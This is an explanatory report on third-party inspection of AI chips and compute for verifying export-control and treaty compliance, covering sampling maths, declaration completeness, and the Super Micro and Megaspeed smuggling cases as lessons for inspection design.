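# Third-party inspection of AI chips and computing power to verify compliance with agreements

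## What an inspection of AI chips can and cannot show

Third-party inspection of AI chips is a way to check whether the holder of the chips follows rules it has accepted about where they are and what it uses them for. These rules may come from a sales contract, one country's export law or an agreement between states. The inspector belongs to neither the holder nor the party that relies on the result, and compares hardware and records with the holder's statements. Inspection is one part of verification, which covers all gathering and judging of evidence about compliance, including methods that need no visit, such as satellite images and customs data.

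### Chips, servers and data centres

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running large AI models, such as Nvidia's H100. Training is the long computation that produces a model from data, and inference is running the finished model. AI chips sit inside servers, which are computers in metal cases, often with eight AI chips each alongside ordinary processors, memory and network connections. Servers are mounted in racks in a data centre, a building with the power supply and cooling that thousands of chips need. Training and deploying an advanced model usually requires tens of thousands of chips, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024).

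"Compute", short for computing power, can mean a number of chips, a rate of work in operations per second (FLOP/s, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation), or the total operations in a job (FLOP). Because chip models differ in speed, the research institute Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, using each model's maximum rate in 8-bit arithmetic. It warns that a single number does not capture chips' different strengths. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had a computing capacity of about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from roughly 1.25 to 2.2 million. OpenAI publishes its power capacity, yet an outside estimate can still be off by several hundred thousand H100-equivalents.

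Proposals for agreements about AI focus on compute because the other ingredients, algorithms and data, are hard to control. Anyone who downloads a published algorithm or dataset can easily copy it, and nobody can recall the copies. Chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues argue that large clusters of them draw enough power to be detectable, that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and that anyone with access can count chips and look up their speed.

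Few firms make advanced AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, the Dutch company ASML alone builds the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used to print them, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory they need. Ownership is less concentrated, but Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

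This argument works for large-scale activity but is weaker at smaller scales. A single copy of a trained model runs on relatively little hardware, as Sastry and colleagues concede, so rules tied to chip counts work much better for large training runs than for small deployments.

### The four claims an inspector may test

A company that says it runs a thousand H100s in a given building for a given purpose is making four claims about each chip: the chip exists, it is in that building, it is a genuine and unaltered H100, and the company uses it as agreed. Evidence for one claim does not establish the next.

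The easiest claim to support is that a chip exists. An invoice and a serial number that match the manufacturer's sales records are good evidence that a chip with that number left the factory. But a buyer can resell the chip and keep the paperwork, so these records don't show where it is today.

Inspectors can check a chip's location by visiting it or by using a signal. In the main remote method, a trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message and measures how long the answer takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so an answer that returns within 10 milliseconds puts the chip at most about 1,000 kilometres away. The chip's holder can delay the answer but cannot make it travel faster than light. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out that artificial delay would probably widen the range of possible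 locations, perhaps to the whole globe, which should itself make a regulator suspicious.

The timing method locates whatever device sent the answer. The chip signs the answer with a secret cryptographic key stored in its hardware, which ties the answer to that chip. If someone with physical access extracts the key, another machine can answer from the approved building while the chip works elsewhere. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each processor by its small physical peculiarities instead of a key. They report re-identifying chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

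An inspector who only walks past the racks during a visit can also be misled, because a non-working replica server, such as those at issue in the US prosecution over Super Micro machines, can carry the right label. Establishing that a chip is genuine takes a closer look. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists checks a data-centre inspector could make: matching chip identifiers against the declared inventory, confirming that the site contains only approved models, and looking for signs of tampering. Switching the machine on and timing a known computation would be a stronger test than reading a label. Tampering matters even if the chip works, because a holder who has altered its firmware (the low-level software stored on the device) may also have altered what the chip reports about itself.

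A genuine chip in the right building can still do forbidden work, or do permitted work for a forbidden customer. Renting makes the second problem common enough to worry about. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI, and rent the rest from cloud providers. Companies also rent computing power across borders. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that supplies Chinese firms with computing power from chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Even a perfect location check on those chips would not show who was using them. In November 2026 the US government issued a rule that requires overseas data centres serving companies in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and some other countries to identify their end users.

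Use is also harder to check because it includes what the chips did before the inspector arrived. An inspector can see that a chip is in its rack, but a forbidden training run may have ended the previous week. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore gives inspectors the limited job of counting chips and installing cameras, mainly to ensure that declared chips do not leave. Finding out what the chips computed requires other methods, such as activity logs or re-execution, which means running part of a declared computation again to see whether it gives the recorded result. These methods also have gaps. Wasil and colleagues list doctored logs as a way to evade data-centre inspections, and a successful re-execution confirms that the declared computation yields the declared result but does not show that the chips did nothing else.

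### Declaration, correctness and completeness

Inspections normally begin with a declaration, in which the inspected party states what it holds, where it is and what it is used for. A declaration is correct if what it states is true, and complete if it includes everything the party had to declare. Correctness and completeness are standard terms in nuclear safeguards, the system by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) accounts for nuclear material.

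A party's declaration can be correct about every chip it lists and still be incomplete. Suppose a company holds 12,000 chips and declares 10,000, all of them real, in place and used as declared. An inspector who checks every chip on the list will find no errors, because the other 2,000 are not on it.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, base their scheme on two tasks, verifying that declared uses of compute comply with the rules and verifying that no undeclared uses exist. The second task requires accounting for all use of known data centres and establishing that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. An inspector with free access to a known data centre has a fair chance of accounting for its use, for instance by walking the whole floor instead of only the declared racks, or by comparing the electricity the site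 draws with what the declared chips should need. But an inspector cannot visit a hidden site whose address nobody has supplied.

Supply-chain records are probably the best outside source for checking whether owners have declared all their chips. Inspectors can subtract the declared chips from the number that manufacturers shipped, then try to find the rest. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's figures to show how many chips can be traced with mostly public information. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the company that owned them. It could place only 15% in identified facilities, though it covered only large sites. Of the other 4.5 million chips, about 1.1 million went to China and some 3.4 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. An agreement with mandatory declarations and access to sales records would allow more chips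 to be traced, but a large number would already be in circulation when it began.

### Who does the checking

The weakest arrangement is the self-audit, in which the holder inspects itself and reports the result. Its staff know the site better than any visitor and need no special access, which can be enough to catch honest mistakes. But a self-audit provides little evidence against deliberate diversion, meaning the movement of declared chips to a place, user or purpose that the agreement forbids, because the party that would hide the violation also writes the report.

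The seller or the other state can also carry out checks, but each has a stake in the outcome. A chip company has sales records and technical knowledge, but also a commercial interest in keeping the customer. A government has legal powers, but may have a political interest in finding or overlooking a violation. Under US rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls on chips, carries out the government's checks.

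An independent third party belongs to neither side. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar (2026) lists BIS, the exporting company, and an independent auditor accredited by BIS among the possible checkers for exported chips, and notes that no accreditation system for such auditors exists yet. For remote checks, CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that a certified third party run the servers that measure chip locations, to avoid conflicts of interest. Independence also depends on who pays the auditor, because an auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to please that company so that it is hired again.

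*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) analysed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the states inspected each other 95% of the time. In treaties with many members, an institution's inspectors carried out the inspections in 47.4% of cases, about ten times the bilateral rate. The article gives two reasons: hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to coordinate, and an accused state finds it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as politically motivated. The second reason is the main argument for third-party inspectors in an AI agreement among rivals.

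Staffing may be an obstacle. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' salaries at the IAEA and its chemical-weapons counterpart at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior machine-learning engineers at frontier developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

So far, inspections of AI chips have enforced export rules and sales terms. In the Megaspeed case, Commerce Department agents and Singapore law enforcement carried out on-site checks together, The Korea Times reports. Both were acting for governments, so neither was strictly a third party. As of November 2026, there appears to be no public record of an independent inspection of AI chips under an agreement between states. The United States and China, the two states that matter most, have only begun to talk. In September 2026 they agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.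 Two months later their leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The report mentions no means of checking that promise.

Inspections of AI chips to verify compliance with agreements exist only as proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty whose parties would accept continuous on-site verification of how declared sites use their chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that states could verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Under one scheme, that effort would include installing purpose-built monitoring hardware and setting up a data centre that both sides have verified.

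### How many chips to check

Inspectors will rarely test every chip, because opening servers takes time and interrupts paid work. The usual solution is to test a random sample. A short formula gives the sample's detection probability, which is the chance that an inspection reveals a violation of a given size if there is one.

Let d be the share of declared items that are false, and n the number the inspector draws at random. A single draw misses the false items with probability 1 − d. All n draws miss them with probability (1 − d) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of catching at least one is what remains:

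P ≈ 1 − (1 − d)^n

If a holder declares 10,000 chips, about what a 10-megawatt data centre contains, and 100 of them are missing, d is 0.01. If the inspector checks 300 chips, the probability that none of them is missing is 0.99^300, or about 0.049, so the detection probability is about 95%. The formula is approximate because it allows the same chip to be checked twice. Without repeats, the detection probability is 95.3%.

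| Chips missing out of 10,000 | Detection probability with 300 checks | Checks needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | about 3,000 |
| 50 | 78% | about 600 |
| 100 | 95% | about 300 |
| 500 | over 99.9% | about 60 |

The number of checks needed depends on the share of false items and hardly at all on the size of the fleet. If 1% of a fleet of 100,000 chips (1,000 chips) is missing, 300 checks still have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If inspectors must be able to detect a loss of only 100 chips (0.1%), the same 300 checks would succeed about a quarter of the time. Negotiators have to decide how large a diversion matters before anyone can say whether an inspection is thorough enough.

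The 95% also assumes that the chips are chosen at random and that the holder doesn't learn the choice early enough to prepare. A determined cheat will try to break both assumptions. If the holder's staff steer the visitors to the racks that are in order, the detection probability drops to zero, however many chips the visitors examine.

The check must also recognise a false item. If it does so only half the time, the effective share of false items halves, and 300 checks in the example give a 78% chance of detection instead of 95%. A label check that a replica always passes cannot detect the replica. For each of the four claims, the formula covers only the falsehoods that the chosen test can expose. Sampling serial numbers therefore gives a probability of detecting missing serial numbers, but not of detecting forbidden use.

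A less obvious assumption is that each chip is drawn separately. An inspector could more conveniently check 304 chips by opening 38 servers and checking all eight chips in each. But a thief would probably remove whole servers, in which case checking all eight chips in a server reveals little more than checking one. If the 100 missing chips filled 12 or 13 of the site's 1,250 servers, opening 38 at random would find a gap only about 32% of the time.

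A clean sample means that a shortfall of 100 chips or more would probably have shown up, although a shortfall of ten could easily have escaped. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the holder is honest. A missing chip does not prove diversion, since it may be in a repair shop. The formula also applies only to the correctness of the declared list, because the inspector draws the sample from that list and chips that were never on it cannot be selected.

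### Detection, prevention and deterrence

On-site inspection is a way to detect violations that have happened or are under way. An inspector who finds an empty rack has evidence of a violation but has not stopped the chips from being removed. Preventive policies make a violation impossible, or at least physically difficult. The preventive policies that Koopmanschap and Barten catalogue include limits on the data rate between chips, advance approval of training runs, and kill-switches that disable a chip.

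Inspection can still deter cheating if the holder expects to lose by it. Let p be the probability of detection, s the probability that a penalty follows a finding, L the size of the penalty and G the gain from cheating. A cheating holder loses on average when p × s × L is larger than G. Suppose a diversion is worth $10 million, which the holder keeps even if caught, and inspectors would detect it 95% of the time. If a penalty always followed a finding, it would have to exceed about $10.5 million to deter the holder. If a penalty followed only one finding in ten, it would have to exceed about $105 million. Raising p from 95% to 99% would lower that second figure only to about $101 million, and inspectors do not control s.

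The sooner a violation is detected, the less the violator gains. A smuggler who loses the chips after a week has gained little, but a state that completes a forbidden training run before anyone notices keeps the model even if its hardware is confiscated. Wasil and colleagues therefore ask for warning signs that are both reliable and early enough to appear before a violator has gained any meaningful advantage.

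AI Frontiers argues that a location check that is not fully secure would still raise smugglers' risk of being caught and let BIS act faster. Avellar similarly argues that a check is useful if it makes evasion more costly. CSET accepts that location checks can give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, but holds that their shortcomings have had too little attention. These sources disagree mostly about how much the checks help, which depends on who is trying to evade them. Higher costs may deter a reseller working for profit, but a government that wants a particular training run may be willing to pay them.

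A chip holder can also refuse to let inspectors in. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement may treat refusal as a violation or as a sign of one, as is done in nuclear non-proliferation. This closes the loophole only if some state is willing to pursue the violation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues reviewed the arms-control record and found that states have not used challenge inspections, which one party can demand on suspicion, when a great power backed the suspect. They propose that unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation.

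## The Super Micro prosecution: non-working servers at inspections

On 19 March 2026 US prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment against three people tied to Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's AI chips. They accuse the three of diverting servers to China without the required US export licence, and of showing inspectors non-working replicas of machines that had already left. The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded Super Micro and sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Sun has pleaded guilty and Liaw not guilty, while Chang has not appeared in court. Most of the details are still allegations.

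### The alleged diversion

The U.S. Department of Justice's press release *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes how the servers allegedly reached China. Liaw and Chang had executives of a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call "Company-1", order servers from Super Micro as if for that company's own use. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to the buyer. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes before they went on to China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*, the buyer was a Thai company and the servers went to the Chinese technology group Alibaba, which denies receiving them.

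Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth of US-assembled servers, about a fifth of that total, went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. The release gives no diversion figure for any other period, though headlines often report the full $2.5 billion as the value of the diverted goods.

The number of diverted servers is less clear. In the department's other release, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, an FBI official refers to "hundreds of servers", but the Manhattan office's version has "significant quantities" instead. Both releases mention thousands of replicas, which would suggest that more than a few hundred real servers were missing.

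*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) recounts from the indictment that Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits as the buyer's orders grew. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted, and that Chang helped produce false leases to suggest that the buyer had enough data-centre space for its purchases.

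A lease is weak evidence of space, and an auditor could have asked about electricity instead. Auditors later recorded 2,107 servers. If each held eight chips, they would contain 16,856 chips and need roughly 17 megawatts. A utility can confirm whether a site has a connection of that size. A buyer might still have an honest reason to keep servers in boxes, such as a delayed data centre, but the auditor could then visit the building site.

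### The August 2025 audit

The buyer's paperwork presented it as the end user, and it was supposedly storing the servers in warehouses. Super Micro's own compliance team checked in August 2025 and recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. Prosecutors allege that the team saw non-working replicas and that the real machines were already in China. EconoTimes does not break down the count, so a few of the 2,107 may have been real.

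At least one auditor may not have seen even the replicas in person. Scannell, in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia AI*, reports an allegation that Sun sent photos and videos of the staged machines to a compliance auditor who was "off-site enjoying entertainment paid for" by the buyer. EconoTimes reports this episode together with the August count. Prosecutors also allege that Chang worked with the buyer's executives to manage access during audits and arranged for a "friendly" auditor.

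The Justice Department's release mentions no attempt to switch a server on, open its case or read a chip's identity electronically. According to the release, the replicas did not work, so any serious attempt to run one would have failed.

### The December 2025 inspection

The US Commerce Department arranged its own visit in December 2025. The visit was a post-shipment verification, a type of end-use check in which officials from the exporting country confirm that goods are at the location and with the recipient named in the documents. On 18 December, the day before the inspection, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing replicas, some of which had already been used in August. The two allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes, then repacked the replicas in Super Micro's packaging.

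EconoTimes reports that Sun allegedly attended the inspection too and answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that, according to the indictment, he also made false statements to a Commerce Department officer.

Unlike Super Micro's auditors, these officials had no sale to protect. Yet the alleged preparations make sense only if Sun expected them to check boxes, labels and serial numbers, as the auditors did. The Justice Department describes the staging as an attempt to pass the inspection, but does not disclose in its release what the officials tested or concluded, so they may have recognised the replicas.

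### Allegation, admission and finding

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 under a deal with prosecutors, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026), published two days later. EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November, but Sun cannot have entered the plea then if the press had covered it a month earlier. The Indian Express lists the four counts as conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The charges that prosecutors announced in March did not include obstruction. Sun must provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask for it, and he is due to be sentenced on 8 September 2027.

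His plea makes the core of the prosecutors' account much more credible. But it is not a finding against Liaw, and it does not by itself establish details such as how many of the 2,107 servers were replicas.

The evidence about the inspections has not yet been tested at trial. Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). Rubenfeld (2026), in *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*, reported that the court had postponed his trial to March 2027 because a grand jury had demanded documents from Super Micro that could matter to his defence. On 1 December 2026, EconoTimes gave his court date as 3 May 2027 but did not say whether the trial would start then.

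Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro. Its independent directors opened an investigation in April 2026 with the help of a law firm and a consultancy. In August the company said that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme, but no court has examined that conclusion.

### Why a full count could detect nothing

The sampling formula needs one more term here, the probability r that the check recognises a false item. With a share d of false items and n items checked, it becomes:

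P ≈ 1 − (1 − d × r)^n

If all 2,107 servers were replicas, d is 1. If the auditor only reads labels and every replica has the right label, r is 0. The detection probability is then 1 − 1^2107, which is zero, and it would be zero for any number of servers checked. Counting every server removes the risk that a sample misses the replicas, but it doesn't help an auditor whose check can't distinguish replicas from real servers.

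If the replicas resemble each other, an auditor who accepts the first one as a server will probably accept them all, so inspecting more of them adds little chance of detection. If the auditor instead had an independent 1% chance of recognising each replica, inspecting 2,107 of them would almost certainly expose at least one.

Counting labels can still reveal that some are missing. If the papers list 2,107 serial numbers and the warehouse has 2,100, the auditor can ask about the other seven. This helps detect theft by a careless employee but does little against someone who can produce labels.

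### What other checks would have added

Switching on a single server would have exposed a warehouse containing only replicas. The auditor must choose the server and measure how long it takes to run a known computation, since working lights and fans are weak evidence that a server is real. If half of the 2,107 machines were real, testing five at random would have about a 97% chance of finding at least one replica.

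Such tests would also make cheating more expensive. To have a 50% chance of passing five tests, the holder could replace at most about 13% of the servers (about 270) and would have to keep the other 1,800 or so. With ten tests, the limit falls to about 140 servers. A smuggler whose business depends on selling nearly all the servers could not operate within these limits.

A storage warehouse may not be able to supply the several kilowatts of power that an eight-chip server needs to run. The auditor could take a few machines to a data centre to test them, but would have to keep control of them on the way.

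A buyer could borrow working servers for the day of the inspection, so a server that works may not be the one on the invoice. A cryptographic identity check addresses this. The inspector has the chip sign a message with its secret key and compares the signature with the manufacturer's record for that chip. Only a powered chip can sign, so the check includes part of the powered-on test. If the manufacturer recorded which chips went into which server, the check also links the hardware to a particular sale. A sticker is less reliable because someone can move it to another machine. The inspector still has to make sure that the signature comes from the machine in the room.

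A seal would have helped if Super Micro had attached it at the factory, where staff knew the server was real. It would have had to break on removal, unlike the stickers in this case, and be hard to copy. If auditors had sealed the boxes of replicas in August without testing the contents, an inspector in December could have confirmed only that nobody had opened them since.

An unannounced visit would probably have made the deception harder. The work that the cameras recorded on 18 December depended on knowing that inspectors were coming, and without notice the inspectors might have found replicas with missing or wrong labels. But the replicas had existed since at least August, and surprise would probably not have helped an inspector recognise a well-labelled one.

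An auditor who was not the buyer's guest would have been more likely to visit the warehouse. The inspected party chooses what its photos and videos show, so an audit that relies on them is close to a self-audit. But a visit alone would not have been enough. The buyer is not alleged to have entertained the Commerce Department's officials, and Sun still had replicas ready for them.

If only one of these measures had been available, the best choice would have been the identity check, run on a few randomly chosen servers. Any replica would have failed it, and the result depends little on the inspector's skill at recognizing hardware by sight. An independent inspector would still have to choose the machines and report the result.

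### Auditor independence in practice

Even a conscientious compliance auditor at Super Micro would have found it hard to fail the customer being audited. Super Micro earned billions of dollars from that customer, and one of the people accused of undermining the auditors' work sat on Super Micro's board. The customer also controlled the warehouses and allegedly paid for an auditor's entertainment at least once.

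A separate prosecution in Houston involves a more direct attempt to influence inspectors. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports that prosecutors charged a business executive, Benlin Yuan, with helping to recruit inspectors for mislabelled chips and telling them not to reveal that the chips were going to China.

Super Micro's financial auditor, Ernst & Young, had more leverage. It resigned in the middle of its audit in October 2024. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro’s cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*, quotes the firm as saying it could "no longer rely on" what management and the board's audit committee told it. Without an auditor, Super Micro could not file its annual report and risked having trading in its shares suspended. Ernst & Young's complaint was about governance and financial statements, and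 has no public link to the alleged diversion.

The auditor's resignation put pressure on Super Micro because a listed company needs an auditor's signature. A chip auditor's refusal to sign would not affect the seller if shipments continued anyway. In the alleged scheme, company staff could place a hold on a shipment, but senior colleagues could work to have it lifted. An outside auditor would have a stronger position if the seller needed a clean report before making further deliveries and could not overrule it.

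Even under that arrangement, the audited company can look for a more accommodating firm. Super Micro announced a replacement within weeks of Ernst & Young's resignation. A special committee of one board member then found no evidence of fraud and said the facts did not support the resignation. The committee may have been right, but outsiders had little reason to treat its conclusion as independent.

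### How the scheme came to light

In its releases, the Justice Department describes evidence that includes the camera recordings, false documents, and messages in which the defendants allegedly discussed quantities, destinations in China and ways to deceive the compliance team. It does not say what first alerted investigators, who operated the cameras, or how investigators obtained the messages, which the defendants had sent through encrypted apps.

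The Justice Department had subpoenaed Super Micro before the diversion case, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Indictment of Super Micro Co-Founder Has a Long Backstory* (2026). The subpoenas came after a critical report in August 2024 by Hindenburg Research, a firm that bet on falling share prices. Hindenburg had criticised Super Micro for rehiring Liaw, who resigned in 2018 after an internal accounting investigation. It is not known whether the subpoenas led to the diversion case.

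The inspections were probably more useful than their apparent failure suggests. The audit created the need for thousands of replicas, and the December visit prompted the relabelling that the cameras recorded. Even an inspection that detects no cheating can force a cheater to do extra work in front of cameras and accomplices. This helps only if someone later obtains the recordings or persuades an accomplice to talk.

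Cameras can record what happens between inspectors' visits, but someone has to watch the recordings, and the holder must not be able to switch the cameras off or edit the footage. Purchase records can be checked before the goods leave. The growth in Company-1's orders led to holds on shipments, whereas many of the servers were allegedly gone by the time of the August audit.

Informants and undercover agents can explain what a suspicious record means. In one of the Houston cases, an undercover agent watched workers put false brand labels on Nvidia chips in a New Jersey warehouse on 12 May 2025. Federal agents seized more than $30 million worth of equipment the next day. In the Super Micro case, Sun promised to cooperate about a year and a half after the spring 2025 shipments, too late to stop those exports, though his cooperation can still help a prosecution.

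Prosecutions reveal successful undercover operations but not the shipments that no informant mentioned, so they are not good evidence that undercover work generally detects diversion better than inspection does. In another of the Houston cases, prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth of chips reached China before the authorities stopped the rest.

Even a perfect audit in August 2025 would have come about three months after the shipments that prosecutors value at $510 million. Prosecutors do not report recovering any of those servers in their releases.

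## Megaspeed: site visits and disputed evidence of diversion

Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company, rents out computing power from Nvidia chips in Malaysia and Indonesia. The US government has investigated it since 2024 on suspicion that some of those chips ended up in China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. US officials, police and Nvidia staff made site visits that settled little, partly because they seem to have lacked a reliable count of the chips they should find. As of early December 2026, there appear to be no public US charges against the company and no public finding that it broke export rules.

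Megaspeed split off from 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company, in 2023, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. It set up a Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, which soon bought nearly $2 billion worth of Nvidia's most advanced products. Most of the chips came from the US branch of a Chinese company, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. Thairath Online, citing Malaysian and Indonesian customs data, reports that Megaspeed had imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion by November 2025. More than half were Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100.

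### What the officials could check

The US Commerce and Justice departments described their investigation in a joint statement on 17 November 2026, which Hindustan Times quotes at length. Commerce opened the case in 2024 after its monitoring found signs of possible diversion. The first check mentioned in press accounts of the statement is a May 2025 request to Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.

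In an earlier check in September 2024, US officials visited a Speedmatrix data centre in Malaysia and found some of the chips still in their boxes, according to 聯合新聞網's *禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國？*, a Taiwanese summary of a New York Times report. The officials suspected that the chips might be bound for China but had no conclusive evidence.

A delayed data centre could have explained the boxes, as with the Super Micro servers. Officials could have tested that explanation by recording serial numbers and returning a few months later to check whether the same chips were running in racks. It is not publicly known whether they did.

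On 24 June 2025 BIS carried out a post-shipment verification at Megaspeed, the same type of check as the December visit in the Super Micro case. The joint statement describes it as a joint operation with Singaporean law enforcement. But *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, calls the BIS check "voluntary" and says that Singapore learned of the US interest in Megaspeed only through it. Singapore's police had been investigating the company since February 2025 over possibly false declarations about server purchases, and they interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive, in that investigation on the day of the BIS check.

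Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so BIS probably needed Megaspeed's consent to visit. If Megaspeed could refuse a visit, it could also negotiate what the visitors saw.

The check's location was a bigger limitation. According to the ministry, the servers had passed through Singapore on their way to Malaysia without entering the local market. BIS officials at Megaspeed in Singapore could question managers and read documents, but they could not count servers in Malaysia. Neither government has published what the check found about the chips.

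Singapore's police had the same problem, because they needed records from abroad to find out whether the servers had left Malaysia for another destination. They asked Super Micro, one of the suppliers, but got limited cooperation. They raised this with US authorities on 7 July 2025 and several times from September onwards, with limited results. In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence that Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. They issued her a stern warning for knowingly giving them inaccurate information, and Singapore barred her from returning. Megaspeed has said that Singapore's investigation ended without adverse action against it, but in November 2026 the ministry described the investigation of the company as ongoing.

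### Nvidia's own visits

Nvidia visited more of the hardware than any government is known to have visited. It made spot checks across Megaspeed's Southeast Asian sites several times in 2025, according to the Bloomberg report *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (Free Malaysia Today, 2026). That autumn, it saw vast quantities of AI servers at Megaspeed's largest site, in a Malaysian data centre owned by a unit of the investment firm Bain Capital. In October, Nvidia told the New York Times that it had found no evidence of diversion and had confirmed that Megaspeed was based in Singapore and had no Chinese shareholders.

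A seller knows the product, can make inspection a condition of sale, and can inspect in other countries without asking their governments for legal help. Nvidia requires buyers of high-end servers to certify how and where they will use the servers and to accept in-person inspections, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, a syndicated New York Times investigation.

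Much of Nvidia's vetting focused on the customer rather than the chips. In 2025, Gregory Allen, then a researcher at a Washington think tank, asked Nvidia how it prevented smuggling. Four executives told him that the company checked whether buyers had enough electricity to run the chips, where they were incorporated, who backed them and whether they had Chinese owners. A buyer could pass all of these checks and later ship servers to China.

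Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also argued that large-scale smuggling was implausible because a Blackwell system weighs nearly two tonnes. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including an Nvidia employee, over the smuggling of 74 Blackwell servers to China, and one defendant had asked by text message for a driver with a forklift.

Nvidia had a seller's usual interest in keeping its customer, which gave it a conflict of interest in the site visits. An independent inspectorate would have to exclude anyone with a financial or personal tie to the company being inspected.

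In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list, which the joint statement cites as a step in the case. But shipping records that the New York Times reviewed show more than $800 million worth of Nvidia hardware reaching the Malaysian subsidiary between October 2025 and February 2026. Nvidia has said that it had Commerce's permission for shipments, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. It may also be that the block named only the parent company and not its subsidiaries, or that it did not apply to the server makers that resell Nvidia's chips. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, has asked whether the block covered Speedmatrix, and Commerce had not answered when the joint statement came out.

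### The missing 50,000 chips

Nvidia told the US government that its inspections had found Megaspeed's hardware where it was supposed to be. But Nvidia had apparently undercounted the chips that Megaspeed bought through Nvidia's hardware partners by 50,000, according to a Bloomberg analysis of trade records cited in Business Today's *Nvidia intervened in US’ probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling case*. Nvidia later said that it had inspected additional warehouses containing the uncounted hardware, but declined to say how many chips it found there.

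The error is easy to make because Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers such as Super Micro and Gigabyte, and its invoices for those chips name the server maker instead of the final buyer. To learn what Megaspeed received, Nvidia has to add its partners' sales to its own.

Inspectors can expose an incomplete list by counting chips if the unlisted chips are at the sites they visit. Suppose a buyer receives 136,000 chips and the seller's list shows 86,000. If inspectors count 86,000, the other 50,000 were elsewhere, perhaps in an ordinary warehouse or abroad.

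To avoid this, an inspector has to reconcile records from different sources. The basic sum is:

chips that should be present = chips received − chips with a documented departure

Sales records from every supplier give the number of chips the holder has acquired, and customs data provide a check on it. Export papers, returns and repair records give the number that have left the holder's possession. The inspector subtracts the second number from the first and compares the result with a count at all of the holder's sites.

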